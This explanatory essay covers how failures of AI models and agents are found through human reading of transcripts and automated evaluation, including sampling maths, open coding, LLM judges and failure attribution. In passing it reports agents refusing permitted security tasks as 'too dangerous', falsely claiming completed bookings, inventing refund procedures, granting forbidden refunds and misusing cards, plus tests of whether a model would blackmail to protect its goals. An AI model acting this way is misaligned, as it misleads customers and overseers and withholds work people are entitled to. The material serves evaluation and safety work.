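# Human inspection and automated evaluation in finding failures of AI models

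## What it takes to find a model's failures

Language models are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to produce new text, such as answers, computer code and instructions to other software. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't learn how it will fail by reading its program. They have to run it and examine its output. They call this evaluation, or "evals" for short, and they need it to improve the model because they can only fix the failures they know about.

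Until a few years ago, people looked for a model's failures mostly by reading its outputs. Models now do much of this work. They select the outputs that deserve attention, grade them, label them as training data, generate situations in which another model might misbehave, and write the fix. People read fewer outputs as a result, and whether anything is lost depends on the task.

People and machines both read the *transcript*, the full record of one run of a model. It includes the messages, the model's calls to tools such as a database, and the results of those calls. Some writers call it a "trace" or "log". A run may be one question and one answer, but an *agent*, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can run for thousands of steps.

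### What counts as a failure

Suppose an online shop lets an AI assistant look up orders and issue refunds. The assistant has 10,000 conversations a month and must follow a written policy that allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase. A customer writes about a broken kettle on day 34, and the assistant gives a refund.

That is a failure in this shop, but the same words and the same payment would be good service in a shop that lets its staff make exceptions for faulty goods. The difference lies in what the shop wants, which can't be learned from the transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the companies that deploy an agent know best which runs count as failures, since that depends on their industry, their customers and the rules they work under.

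A written test does not always settle whether a model has failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked the run as failed. Anthropic thought the customer had got a better solution than the one the test expected, but an airline might well consider the run a failure.

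A shop learns little about its own agent from a model's score on a public benchmark, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models in general. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that grew out of courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. The shop needs to know whether the agent picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer it had, and a graduate-level science exam doesn't test either.

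A run that looks fine at the end can also contain a failure. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and searched the logs with the help of language models. They found behaviours that nobody had reported before, including agents misusing credit cards while booking flights.

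Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in τ-Bench Airline, which tests an agent serving simulated airline customers. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal scores. But on 13 tasks in which the customer kept pushing for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbade. A shop choosing a model to handle refunds would want to know about this difference.

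Failing scores need the same inspection. In that study, 25 of the 50 tasks had faults of their own, such as an expected answer that contradicted the policy. When the researchers left those tasks out, the share of tasks an agent gets right five times out of five roughly doubled on average, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Sometimes agents score low because they give up. Britain's AI Security Institute found several doing this on difficult tasks when it went through transcripts from its own tests, with about 30% of their messages declaring the task unsolvable.

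### Discovery and measurement

A *failure mode* is a named kind of failure that recurs across transcripts, such as "pays refunds after day 30". *Measurement* is counting how often a known failure mode occurs. *Discovery* is finding a kind of failure that nobody has named yet, which has to happen before anyone can count it.

Suppose the shop has three checks. Every refund must fall within the 30 days, every amount must match the price paid, and the assistant must never announce a refund before the payment system has confirmed it. All 10,000 conversations pass all three. But the assistant has been falsely telling every customer it turns down that they can still claim a refund by sending in a form within 90 days. None of the checks catches this because no money moves.

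Something similar happened at Air Canada in November 2022, when the chatbot on its website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case illustrates the failure but cannot show how testing missed it.

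Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes several weeks of user complaints that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had got worse. One cause was a new instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested the change for weeks and seen no drop in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

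Another cause was a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past several human code reviewers as well as the automated tests, which suggests that human inspection is not a sufficient remedy. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code along with the surrounding code. Users reported both problems after encountering them in the outputs, and no inspector had caught either one beforehand.

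More measurement against the same list would not have helped. The hamel.dev guide says that a tool that automatically tunes a model's instructions to raise a score can do better on known failures, "but it cannot discover new ones". A model given a vague instruction, such as to flag any conversation that seems unfair to the customer, may well flag something nobody had listed, though someone still has to notice that the flagged conversations share a new problem and name it.

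### The work as a loop

In practice, people alternate between discovering failures and measuring them. The order below follows the hamel.dev guide fairly closely. The guide's advice comes from its teachers' experience, not experiments, and they describe it as opinions about what works in most cases.

1. Gather outputs. The shop pulls transcripts from its 10,000 conversations, or makes up customers if the assistant has not opened for business yet.
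2. Read them, and write free notes on what is wrong in each one, with no categories fixed in advance. This is *open coding*, a method from qualitative social research.
3. Name the failure modes, by grouping the notes that describe the same trouble: "invents a claim form", "asks for the order number twice".
4. Decide which ones matter. A false promise about money probably comes before a clumsy greeting.
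5. Build checks for those, so that the team can count them.
6. Fix the model. That may mean rewriting its instructions, training it further, or repairing the software around it.
7. Check again, on fresh transcripts too, since a fix can bring failures of its own.

Reading and grading transcripts changes a person's standards, an effect called *criteria drift*. For example, someone may start by checking whether the assistant passed difficult refunds to a human, as the policy requires, then realise after a few transcripts that the handover itself frustrates customers.

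People and three kinds of automation can take part in the loop. A *code check* is a fixed program that tests an output, such as a database query for refunds dated after day 30. It suits any rule that a programmer can state exactly. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or classify another model's output. It suits questions that take some judgement, such as whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly. An *auditing agent* helps mainly with gathering. It invents test situations, runs them on the target model and reports what it finds. *Human inspection* means that a person reads outputs or transcripts directly, not only scores or summaries of them. It can be used at every step, but it is slow. At three minutes a conversation, reading the shop's monthly traffic would take 500 hours.

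### How good is a check?

A check can go wrong in two directions. It can miss real failures, and it can raise false alarms.

*Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that a check catches. If people find 10 failures in a batch of conversations and the check catches eight of them, recall is 80%. The *true negative rate* is the share of good outputs that the check correctly passes. If the batch also holds 100 good conversations and the check passes 95, the true negative rate is 95%, and the other five are false alarms. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. The check flagged 13 conversations and eight were real failures, so precision is about 62%.

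Precision depends heavily on how rare the failure is. If the shop runs the same check on a full month of 10,000 conversations, of which 100 contain the failure, it catches 80 and misses 20. But it also flags 5% of the 9,900 good conversations, which adds 495 false alarms. Precision drops to 80 out of 575, or 14%, and whoever reviews the flagged conversations will read about six good ones for every bad one.

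*Kappa* (in full, Cohen's kappa) compares two raters, who may be two people or a person and an LLM judge. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance because two reviewers can agree often even when one of them hasn't read anything. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two reviewers might grade the same 100 conversations. If one reads carefully and fails 10, and the other passes everything without reading, they agree on 90. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. If both read and each fails 10, but only five of those are the same conversations, they again agree on 90 (85 passes and five failures). Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

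### How the work moved from people to models

People first handed over the writing of tests to models. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and early on people did it by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that this limited the number and variety of failures anyone could find. They had one language model write 500,000 questions, which they put to a chatbot. A classifier, here a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

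Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies. In one version, the rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but the questions became less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The classifier only looked for offensive text, so the researchers needed a separate prompt to catch the chatbot giving out real phone numbers. They warned that a flawed classifier could miss some kinds of failure entirely, and offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

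Human red-teaming continued alongside automated evaluation. Later in 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which describes an effort to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. This wording already distinguished discovering harmful outputs from measuring them.

Grading was automated next. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. GPT-4, then a leading model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, but it tended to favor the answer presented first.

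In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing agent that automates four jobs researchers used to do by hand: building the test environment, running the model in it, analysing the transcripts and adding up the results. A researcher describes in plain language something to probe, such as whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals. An auditor model then builds the scene, plays the users and the tools, and talks with the target over many turns. A judge model scores the transcripts and flags the most worrying ones for a person to review. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Researchers still supplied the hypothesis, and at the launch Anthropic reported that the most valuable uses combined the scores with "careful reading of the resulting transcripts".

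## Choosing outputs and reading them by hand

The online shop has 10,000 conversations a month, and its reviewer has time to read about 100 of them. The reviewer can only find failures in the transcripts they read, so the shop first has to decide which 100 to select.

### Five ways to choose

*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares five methods. The table shows how each applies to the refund assistant.

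| Method | What the shop would read | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any 100 conversations, each with the same chance of selection | Failures that occur in only a handful of conversations |
| Clustering | A few from each group of similar conversations, such as late parcels or broken goods | Failures that cut across the groups. If the software groups by topic, a false promise that turns up under every topic won't stand out |
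| Extreme values | The longest or slowest conversations, or those with the most tool calls | Short, smooth failures, such as a forbidden refund paid after two messages |
| Classifier flags | Conversations that a model or an existing check marks as likely failures | Any kind of failure that nobody built the classifier to find |
| Complaints | Conversations that customers rated badly or wrote in about | Failures that customers don't notice, or like. Nobody complains about a refund on day 34 |

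Targeted methods save reading time. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined AI tools that repair reported software bugs. With one of these tools, OpenHands, 80% of successful runs ended within 25 rounds of interaction, but 80% of failed runs ended only within 54, so the long transcripts are a good place to start looking for failures. Successes that took surprisingly few steps can also be suspicious, since the model may have found a shortcut that the test's designers didn't intend. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading them.

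*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) compared three ways of choosing transcripts to read. From recorded runs of the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, it drew 100 at random, 100 from conversations with at least 10 user messages, and 100 using a score based on simple cues that need no language model, such as a customer asking to talk to a human or an agent repeating the same tool call. Three annotators, who didn't know how each transcript had been chosen, judged whether it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one idea about improving the agent. By majority vote, 54% of the random transcripts did, compared with 74% of the long ones and 82% of those chosen using the cues. Among runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, the cues still did better than random selection, 67% to 41%.

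That is a useful saving, but a transcript can be useful to a developer without revealing a new problem. A batch could score 82% and show the same three problems repeatedly. The customers were also simulated, and the annotators differed considerably over what counts as useful, with one marking 57% of the transcripts as useful and another 74%.

Flags can also miss many errors. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents extract data from reports of clinical trials, and people review the table cells flagged because the agents disagree. The flagged 15.6% of cells held 40% of the errors, and the other 60% were in unflagged cells. Reviewing the flagged cells raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random would have raised it to 93.0%.

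A flag also requires someone to have foreseen what the failure looks like. Dubois and colleagues give an example in which agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of computer-security challenges. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had refused to take key steps, often because the steps were "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. They then wrote a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but the researchers learned only by continuing to read transcripts that it had missed clear refusals in different words. The wording also varied from one generation of models to the next.

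This is why Husain and Shankar tell teams to keep some random transcripts in every batch, even after they have good signals. For example, when the shop's assistant turns down a customer, it always mentions a claim form that doesn't exist. These conversations are short and polite, no tool call fails, and the customer has no reason to complain until weeks later, if ever. But if the shop turns down one customer in 20, a random sample of 100 conversations has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of these.

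Random transcripts also show directly how common a failure is. If the shop reads 50 conversations in which customers complained about a refund and finds trouble in 30, it still doesn't know how common trouble is in the other 9,950.

### How many transcripts are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of all conversations, and the shop reads *n* of them at random. Each transcript is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

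1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs in 3% of conversations, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance that none of them contains it is 0.97^100, or about 0.05. If the failure occurs in only 0.1% of conversations, the chance of seeing it is under 10%.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 30 transcripts | Chance of seeing it in 100 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
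|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

Reading 2,995 transcripts at three minutes each would take about 150 hours. A failure rate of 0.1% would affect 10 customers a month. The shop can probably accept that if the failure is greeting a customer twice, but not if it is sending a customer's refund to someone else's card.

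If the shop reads *n* random transcripts and none contains the failure, the same formula shows that the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*. At that rate, a batch of *n* transcripts would be clean only about 5% of the time, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after 100 clean transcripts, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 conversations a month.

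Both results assume that readers recognise the failure whenever it appears. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of catching the 3% failure in 100 transcripts drops from 95% to 78%. A reader may also take a single example for a one-off, and the chance that the batch contains at least two is about 80%.

To find rare failures, the shop has to narrow the search. Suppose 10 conversations a month contain a certain failure, and all 10 are among the 200 in which the payment system returned an error. The failure rate in that group is 5%, so reading 59 of its transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 2,995 transcripts drawn from all conversations. But someone must first suspect that payment errors matter. Dubois and colleagues make a similar point about rare subjects: if 5% of conversations concern a mental health crisis, they should make up more than 5% of what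 reviewers read.

Narrowing the search doesn't always turn up enough failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of automated scanners for which people had to confirm violations by hand. The researchers expected few violations in a random sample, so for each benchmark they aimed to read 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They still struggled to reach 100 confirmed cases, which left wide margins of error on how many violations the scanners caught.

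A sensible batch for the shop might be half random and half targeted. The drawback is a smaller random sample, and 50 random transcripts with no failures only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

### Reading, step by step

Someone now opens the first transcript with a blank column beside it and begins the open coding. For the refund assistant, some of the notes might look like this:

- No. 4: "Day 41, refused, correct. Then tells him to send in the late-claims form within 90 days. Do we have one??"
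- No. 7: "Order number is in her first message. Asks for it again."
- No. 9: "Opened the wrong order (he bought two kettles). Amount wrong too, because of that."
- No. 12: "Refund fine. She also asked if she has to post the toaster back. No answer."
- No. 15: "Says the money arrives Friday. Payment system says nothing about Friday."
- No. 21: "Refused, correct. 'You have 90 days to claim in writing.' Same as 4?"
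- No. 22: "Fine."

The reader notes what went wrong for the customer and leaves diagnosing the cause until later. The hamel.dev guide recommends this because diagnosis slows the reader down, and most causes only matter once the team has decided what to fix. It also recommends noting problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, the reader would note that the assistant said a parcel had shipped but couldn't look up a tracking link, even though the fix is ordinary engineering.

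In number 9, the assistant opened the wrong order, so it read the wrong price and paid the wrong amount. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, suggest that beginners record the first failure in a transcript, because later ones often follow from it. Recording all three errors in number 9 would make them look like separate problems.

The shortcut can miss serious failures. If the assistant asks twice for the order number and later invents a claim form, the reader records the repeated question and may leave out the invented form, which is an unrelated and much worse failure. The shortcut will also undercount false promises after a refusal, because they come near the end of a conversation. Husain and Shankar allow readers to record every independent failure if they have time, which seems the better choice for conversations as short as the shop's.

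Next the reader groups the notes into failure modes. The notes on numbers 4 and 21 describe the same failure in different words, so both go under "invents a way to claim after a refusal". Number 15 could join them in a broader group, "promises something the shop doesn't offer", or stand alone as "invents a payment date". Two groups are probably more useful, because the assistant needs the refund policy to avoid the first mistake and the bank's processing times to avoid the second. Husain and Shankar consider grouping the most important step, and they let a language model help with it.

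The next step is to count the failures. Suppose the shop has read 100 random transcripts and found 14 in which the assistant asks for something the customer has already given, nine with an unanswered question, six with an invented way to claim, four with a refund after day 30, three with an invented payment date and two with the wrong order. These figures are rough. Six in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, or between 200 and 1,300 of this shop's conversations a month. The counts also don't establish which failure matters most. They do show that the assistant has invented ways to claim more than once, and the shop can now build a check for this failure and count it properly. Before that, the reader should go back to the early transcripts, since a failure mode first named at transcript 21 may have gone unrecorded in transcript 3.

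Reviewers stop reading when new transcripts no longer lead them to add a failure mode or revise an existing one, a point qualitative researchers call *theoretical saturation*. Liu and colleagues report reaching it. Two annotators read 50 transcripts of failed runs and drew up nine categories. Four annotators then worked through 150 failed cases, with two annotators per case, and needed no categories beyond a refined version of those nine.

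Saturation is easy to overrate. Once readers have nine categories, they may force an unusual case into one of them when they should add a tenth. Liu and colleagues also read only failed cases, so they couldn't find problems in runs that passed the tests. If the last 30 random transcripts showed nothing new, the 3/*n* rule implies that up to about 10% of all conversations could still contain some kind of failure the reader hasn't seen.

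*CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer to shop for a user, used hand reading only to form hypotheses, which it then tested in controlled experiments. The researchers drew 200 runs at random from the main test, and one of them read a subset without a preset scheme, noting where the agent departed from the user's request. These notes led to a codebook. Software filled in whatever it could take from the action log, such as which products the agent had looked at, and the researcher judged the agent's reasoning.

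### The advice to read 30, then 100

Husain and Shankar recommend collecting about 100 diverse transcripts and having a person annotate at least the first 30 without AI suggestions. An agent may then search the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The hamel.dev guide explains that an agent's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to recognize.

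Like the rest of the guide's advice, these numbers come from practice, and no experiment compared 30 with 15 or 60. Husain and Shankar also sell a course on the method, and the guide includes a discount code for it. The table above suggests that the advice is still reasonable for common failures. A sample of 30 random transcripts will almost certainly show a failure that affects one conversation in 10, and a sample of 100 will probably show one that affects one in 33. Neither sample is a reliable way to find rarer failures. The table's percentages also apply only loosely here, because a diverse pool isn't a random one.

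The time this takes varies widely. For a routine check after a change, the hamel.dev guide suggests 30 minutes for 20 to 50 outputs, or about a minute each. Liu and colleagues spent roughly 100 person-hours on their first 50 transcripts and 620 on the next 150, or more than four hours each for the later ones. Their readers had to follow a programming agent through dozens of steps and work out where it went wrong. For long transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and, for others, reading only the start and end or about five turns on either side of the moment of interest.

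### Why a rubric written first falls short

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the grading rules before reading the outputs. The main evidence for this view is the study that named criteria drift. Shankar led that study, so it and the practical advice aren't independent.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool for writing automated checks, and describes how nine people used it. A language model first reads the instructions given to the model under test and suggests criteria, such as a maximum length. The user edits the list, and a model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some in code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. While these run, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that agree best with the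 grades.

All nine participants had experience building software on language models. They got 100 tweets and a prompt that instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from each tweet, such as people or companies, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Six started by having EvalGen generate criteria, one by writing a criterion, and two by grading five to 10 outputs.

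Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For instance, two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

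Participants interpreted the rule against hashtags differently. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out entirely, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which searched for the # character and so suited only the participant who wanted to keep the name. Both would have accepted a written rule against hashtags without noticing that they disagreed. A third participant, who was wavering over the same rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

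Reviewers using a rubric can also get so absorbed in checking each item that they overlook problems outside the list, according to the hamel.dev guide. One participant who had started with suggested criteria told Shankar and colleagues that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The same paper includes a small test of whether human choice of criteria leads to better checks. The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool that writes its own criteria. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%, with equal rates of false alarms. On 84 records of calls between doctors and patients, both tools caught only a third, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, including an unnecessary one for neutral tone. These results are weak support for human choice of criteria, because the tools also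 differ in how they select checks, and the researchers themselves chose the criteria and graded the outputs.

The study of the nine participants is small too, and it used one short task and an old model. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled people's criteria, and they compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover their students' common mistakes. They didn't test this, however, and 40 minutes is too short to tell. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several evaluation tools that still require users to state their criteria up front, even though those criteria may change as users read outputs.

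### Are readers learning, or adjusting to the model?

The participants may instead have relaxed the proper-noun rule because the model couldn't follow it. If people who read outputs merely adjust their standards to what they happen to see, criteria drift is a reason to distrust their judgment.

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and 10 lay people who had used such services. They gave each participant three tasks for an AI model, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease. The participants first wrote criteria for a good answer after seeing only the task, then revised or added to them after reading three answers from different models. Five language models went through the same two stages.

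Some of the changes look like learning. After reading an answer that recommended harmful diets, one dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. The dietitian based this rule on professional knowledge but hadn't thought to state it before seeing the mistake. The language models, by contrast, added criteria that mostly described what was already in the answers.

But people also copied features of the answers they read. After reading an answer that opened with a verdict on a breakfast cereal, a dietitian added a rule that answers should open with a verdict. Experts who had begun with criteria about clinical or mathematical content moved towards layout and tone. Before reading, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand; afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. They may have first overlooked something important to patients, or the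 three neatly formatted answers may have drawn their attention to formatting. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether the later criteria led to better grading.

Some apparent drift may just be inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate two sets of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart, and hid the same idea in both. Agreement between a person's two ratings of that idea was only moderate (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the average rating barely changed, and people gave about the same weight to criteria such as originality and feasibility each time. Judging a refund is less vague than judging a research idea, so the shop's reader should be more consistent, though probably not perfectly so. In *Plausibility as Failure*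 (2025), people who evaluated model answers over several rounds also drifted, and they relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references.

So the objection is partly right, but it applies more when a reader relaxes a standard than when they add one. If the shop's reader adds a rule because the assistant invented a claim form, the rule is sound however the reader came to it, because a customer was misled. If the reader decides after 60 transcripts that asking for the order number twice is acceptable, that may be sensible tolerance or fatigue, so the decision needs more scrutiny.

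Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, then review the outputs slowly. This conflicts with Husain's advice less than it seems to. The shop already knows that refunds stop at day 30 and that amounts must match the price paid, so it loses nothing by writing these rules down before reading. It should hold off on a detailed rubric for tone, handovers and explanations, where it doesn't yet know what kinds of failures to expect. It can also record every change to a rule, along with the transcript that prompted it. To check whether the reader's grading has shifted, it can mix 10 early transcripts back into the pile without their old grades.

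### Who should read

For most small and medium-sized companies, the hamel.dev guide recommends giving one expert, a "benevolent dictator", the final word on quality. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, while for the refund assistant it would more likely be whoever runs customer service than the engineer who built it. One reader costs less than several and decides faster, and the standards stay coherent even as they change.

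The drawback of relying on one reader is that the team misses whatever that person overlooks. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians asked for exact limits on sugar and fibre, while lay users wanted plain language, a clear layout and affordable food. Engineers and product managers also notice different problems, according to the hamel.dev guide. Engineers spot failed tool calls, while product managers spot that the customer didn't get what they came for. The guide suggests that they read together at first, to build a shared understanding, and later hand over to one person. People who don't know the field can also find faults in specialised products. Husain, for example, has found chatbots that lose track of the conversation when people send several short text messages in a row.

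With several readers, the shop can measure how far they agree. They should grade the same transcripts separately before discussing them, since discussion would hide their differences. Liu and colleagues did this with pairs of annotators and got a kappa between 0.72 and 0.77, which is good agreement for such intricate material. The pairs then talked through their disagreements, and fewer than 8% of cases had to go to the whole group. Disagreements often reveal gaps in the rules, which is reason enough to have two readers despite the expense, at least for the first batch. If one reader passes a day-34 refund for a faulty kettle and another fails it, the shop may find that it has never decided what to do about faulty goods.

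The hamel.dev guide calls hiring an outside firm to do the reading "usually a big mistake". Outside readers don't know the product or its customers, so they label superficially, and the people who could fix the assistant never see it fail. This is again opinion from practice, but criteria drift gives it some support. When a reader's idea of a good answer changes partway through the transcripts, the new idea is among the most valuable results of the exercise, and it won't appear in a contractor's spreadsheet of passes and fails.

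The guide makes exceptions for mechanical tasks, such as checking that an email address is valid, and for work such as translation, which takes skill but no knowledge of the product. It also allows a company to bring in expertise it lacks. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its product, which answers medical questions. An outsider may be necessary when the assistant serves customers in a language nobody at the shop speaks, because machine translation can lose the tone of a refusal, and whether that tone is polite depends on the culture as much as on the words.

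## Having a model read the outputs and name the failures

The shop's reviewer has read 100 conversations and named six failure modes, and a model could read the other 9,900. How much the shop can rely on the model depends on the task. A model can apply categories that people have defined, and it does this well when the categories describe what happened but less well when they describe why. It can also look for the step where a run went wrong, which works on many short runs but few long ones. Inventing the categories is the riskiest task to give a model, because it will nearly always produce a tidy list, and nobody can tell from the list what it merged or left out.

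### Applying categories that people have defined

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI agents spend their effort when they search software for security flaws. Its 200 transcripts contain 32,924 turns (single requests to a model), far too many to label by hand.

Two of the researchers first labelled every turn in 20 transcripts, using categories such as "code localization and understanding", and reached a kappa of 0.81 before discussing their differences. The team then wrote a program that labelled all the turns by fixed rules, and had GPT-6 Astra check the labels against the written definitions. The model found that when an agent opened a file to test a theory about a flaw, the program often recorded this as general reading. The researchers tightened the rule, which helped change 3,128 labels (9.5%), nearly all in the same direction. The share of text processing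 used for reasoning about flaws rose from 4.8% to 17.3%, so the mistake would have distorted one of the study's main findings.

Two researchers then labelled 200 random turns without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic labels matched the human consensus on 188 of these turns (94%), and on 96 of 100 further turns from the boundary that had caused the trouble.

This is good evidence that a model can help label transcripts at scale. But people had written and tested the definitions first, and the labels recorded what an agent was doing, which a reader can usually see. To find out why 67 of the runs had failed, one of the researchers read the transcripts and assigned the causes.

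*SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate devices, used GPT-6 Luna to assign causes to 27,252 failures from a list of twelve labels. GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 399 failures that Luna had attributed to a faulty task or faulty scoring and upheld only 212, which nearly halved the category. The review could only shrink the category, because Sol did not check for faulty tasks among the failures that Luna had attributed to an agent.

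The shop could copy the audit by Lu and colleagues, but it should check each category separately. The reader found an invented payment date in three of 100 conversations. A labeller that never used this category would still be right about the other 97, so overall agreement can be high even when the labeller misses every case of a failure.

### Locating the step where a run went wrong

An agent's mistake can occur many steps before its visible result. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on a reimbursement claim. At step 26 it misread a grade B as an A. At step 75 it therefore applied a 100% allowance when the rules gave 80%, and at step 83 it entered an inflated amount. Changing the amount at step 83 would not correct the misreading. Researchers look for the *decisive error*, usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run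 succeed.

A common test is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents share the work. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, according to Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps. A guess can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

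*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the best 2026 result on this test, with 72.3% accuracy for the agent and 52.7% for the step. In its system, a model works out which earlier outputs each step used. The model then flags steps that may have broken a requirement and follows each error forward to see whether a later step corrected it or passed it on. In one run, an agent fetched a film ranking at step 12, another left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared two rankings at step 16, and the run ended with a count of five shared films instead of six. The system picked step 16 as the error, as the experts had.

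Newer models account for only part of the progress. In *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step 28.3% of the time when given whole transcripts and a plain prompt. Reorganising each transcript first to make related steps easier to compare raised the figure to 46.2%.

The table includes two other tests. LongRCA has much longer runs, averaging 156 steps. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs. Its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure (*ReCast*, 2026).

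| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Luo and colleagues) | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Reorganised transcript, same model (Luo and colleagues) | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | Tracing errors between steps (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA | Reorganised transcript, GLM-5.3-Flash (Luo and colleagues) | 52.3% | 23.6% |
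| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Tracing errors between steps (Deng and colleagues) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Long runs remain hard. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' system found the right step only 17.2% of the time. On LongRCA, the guesses in the table were off by 35 steps on average.

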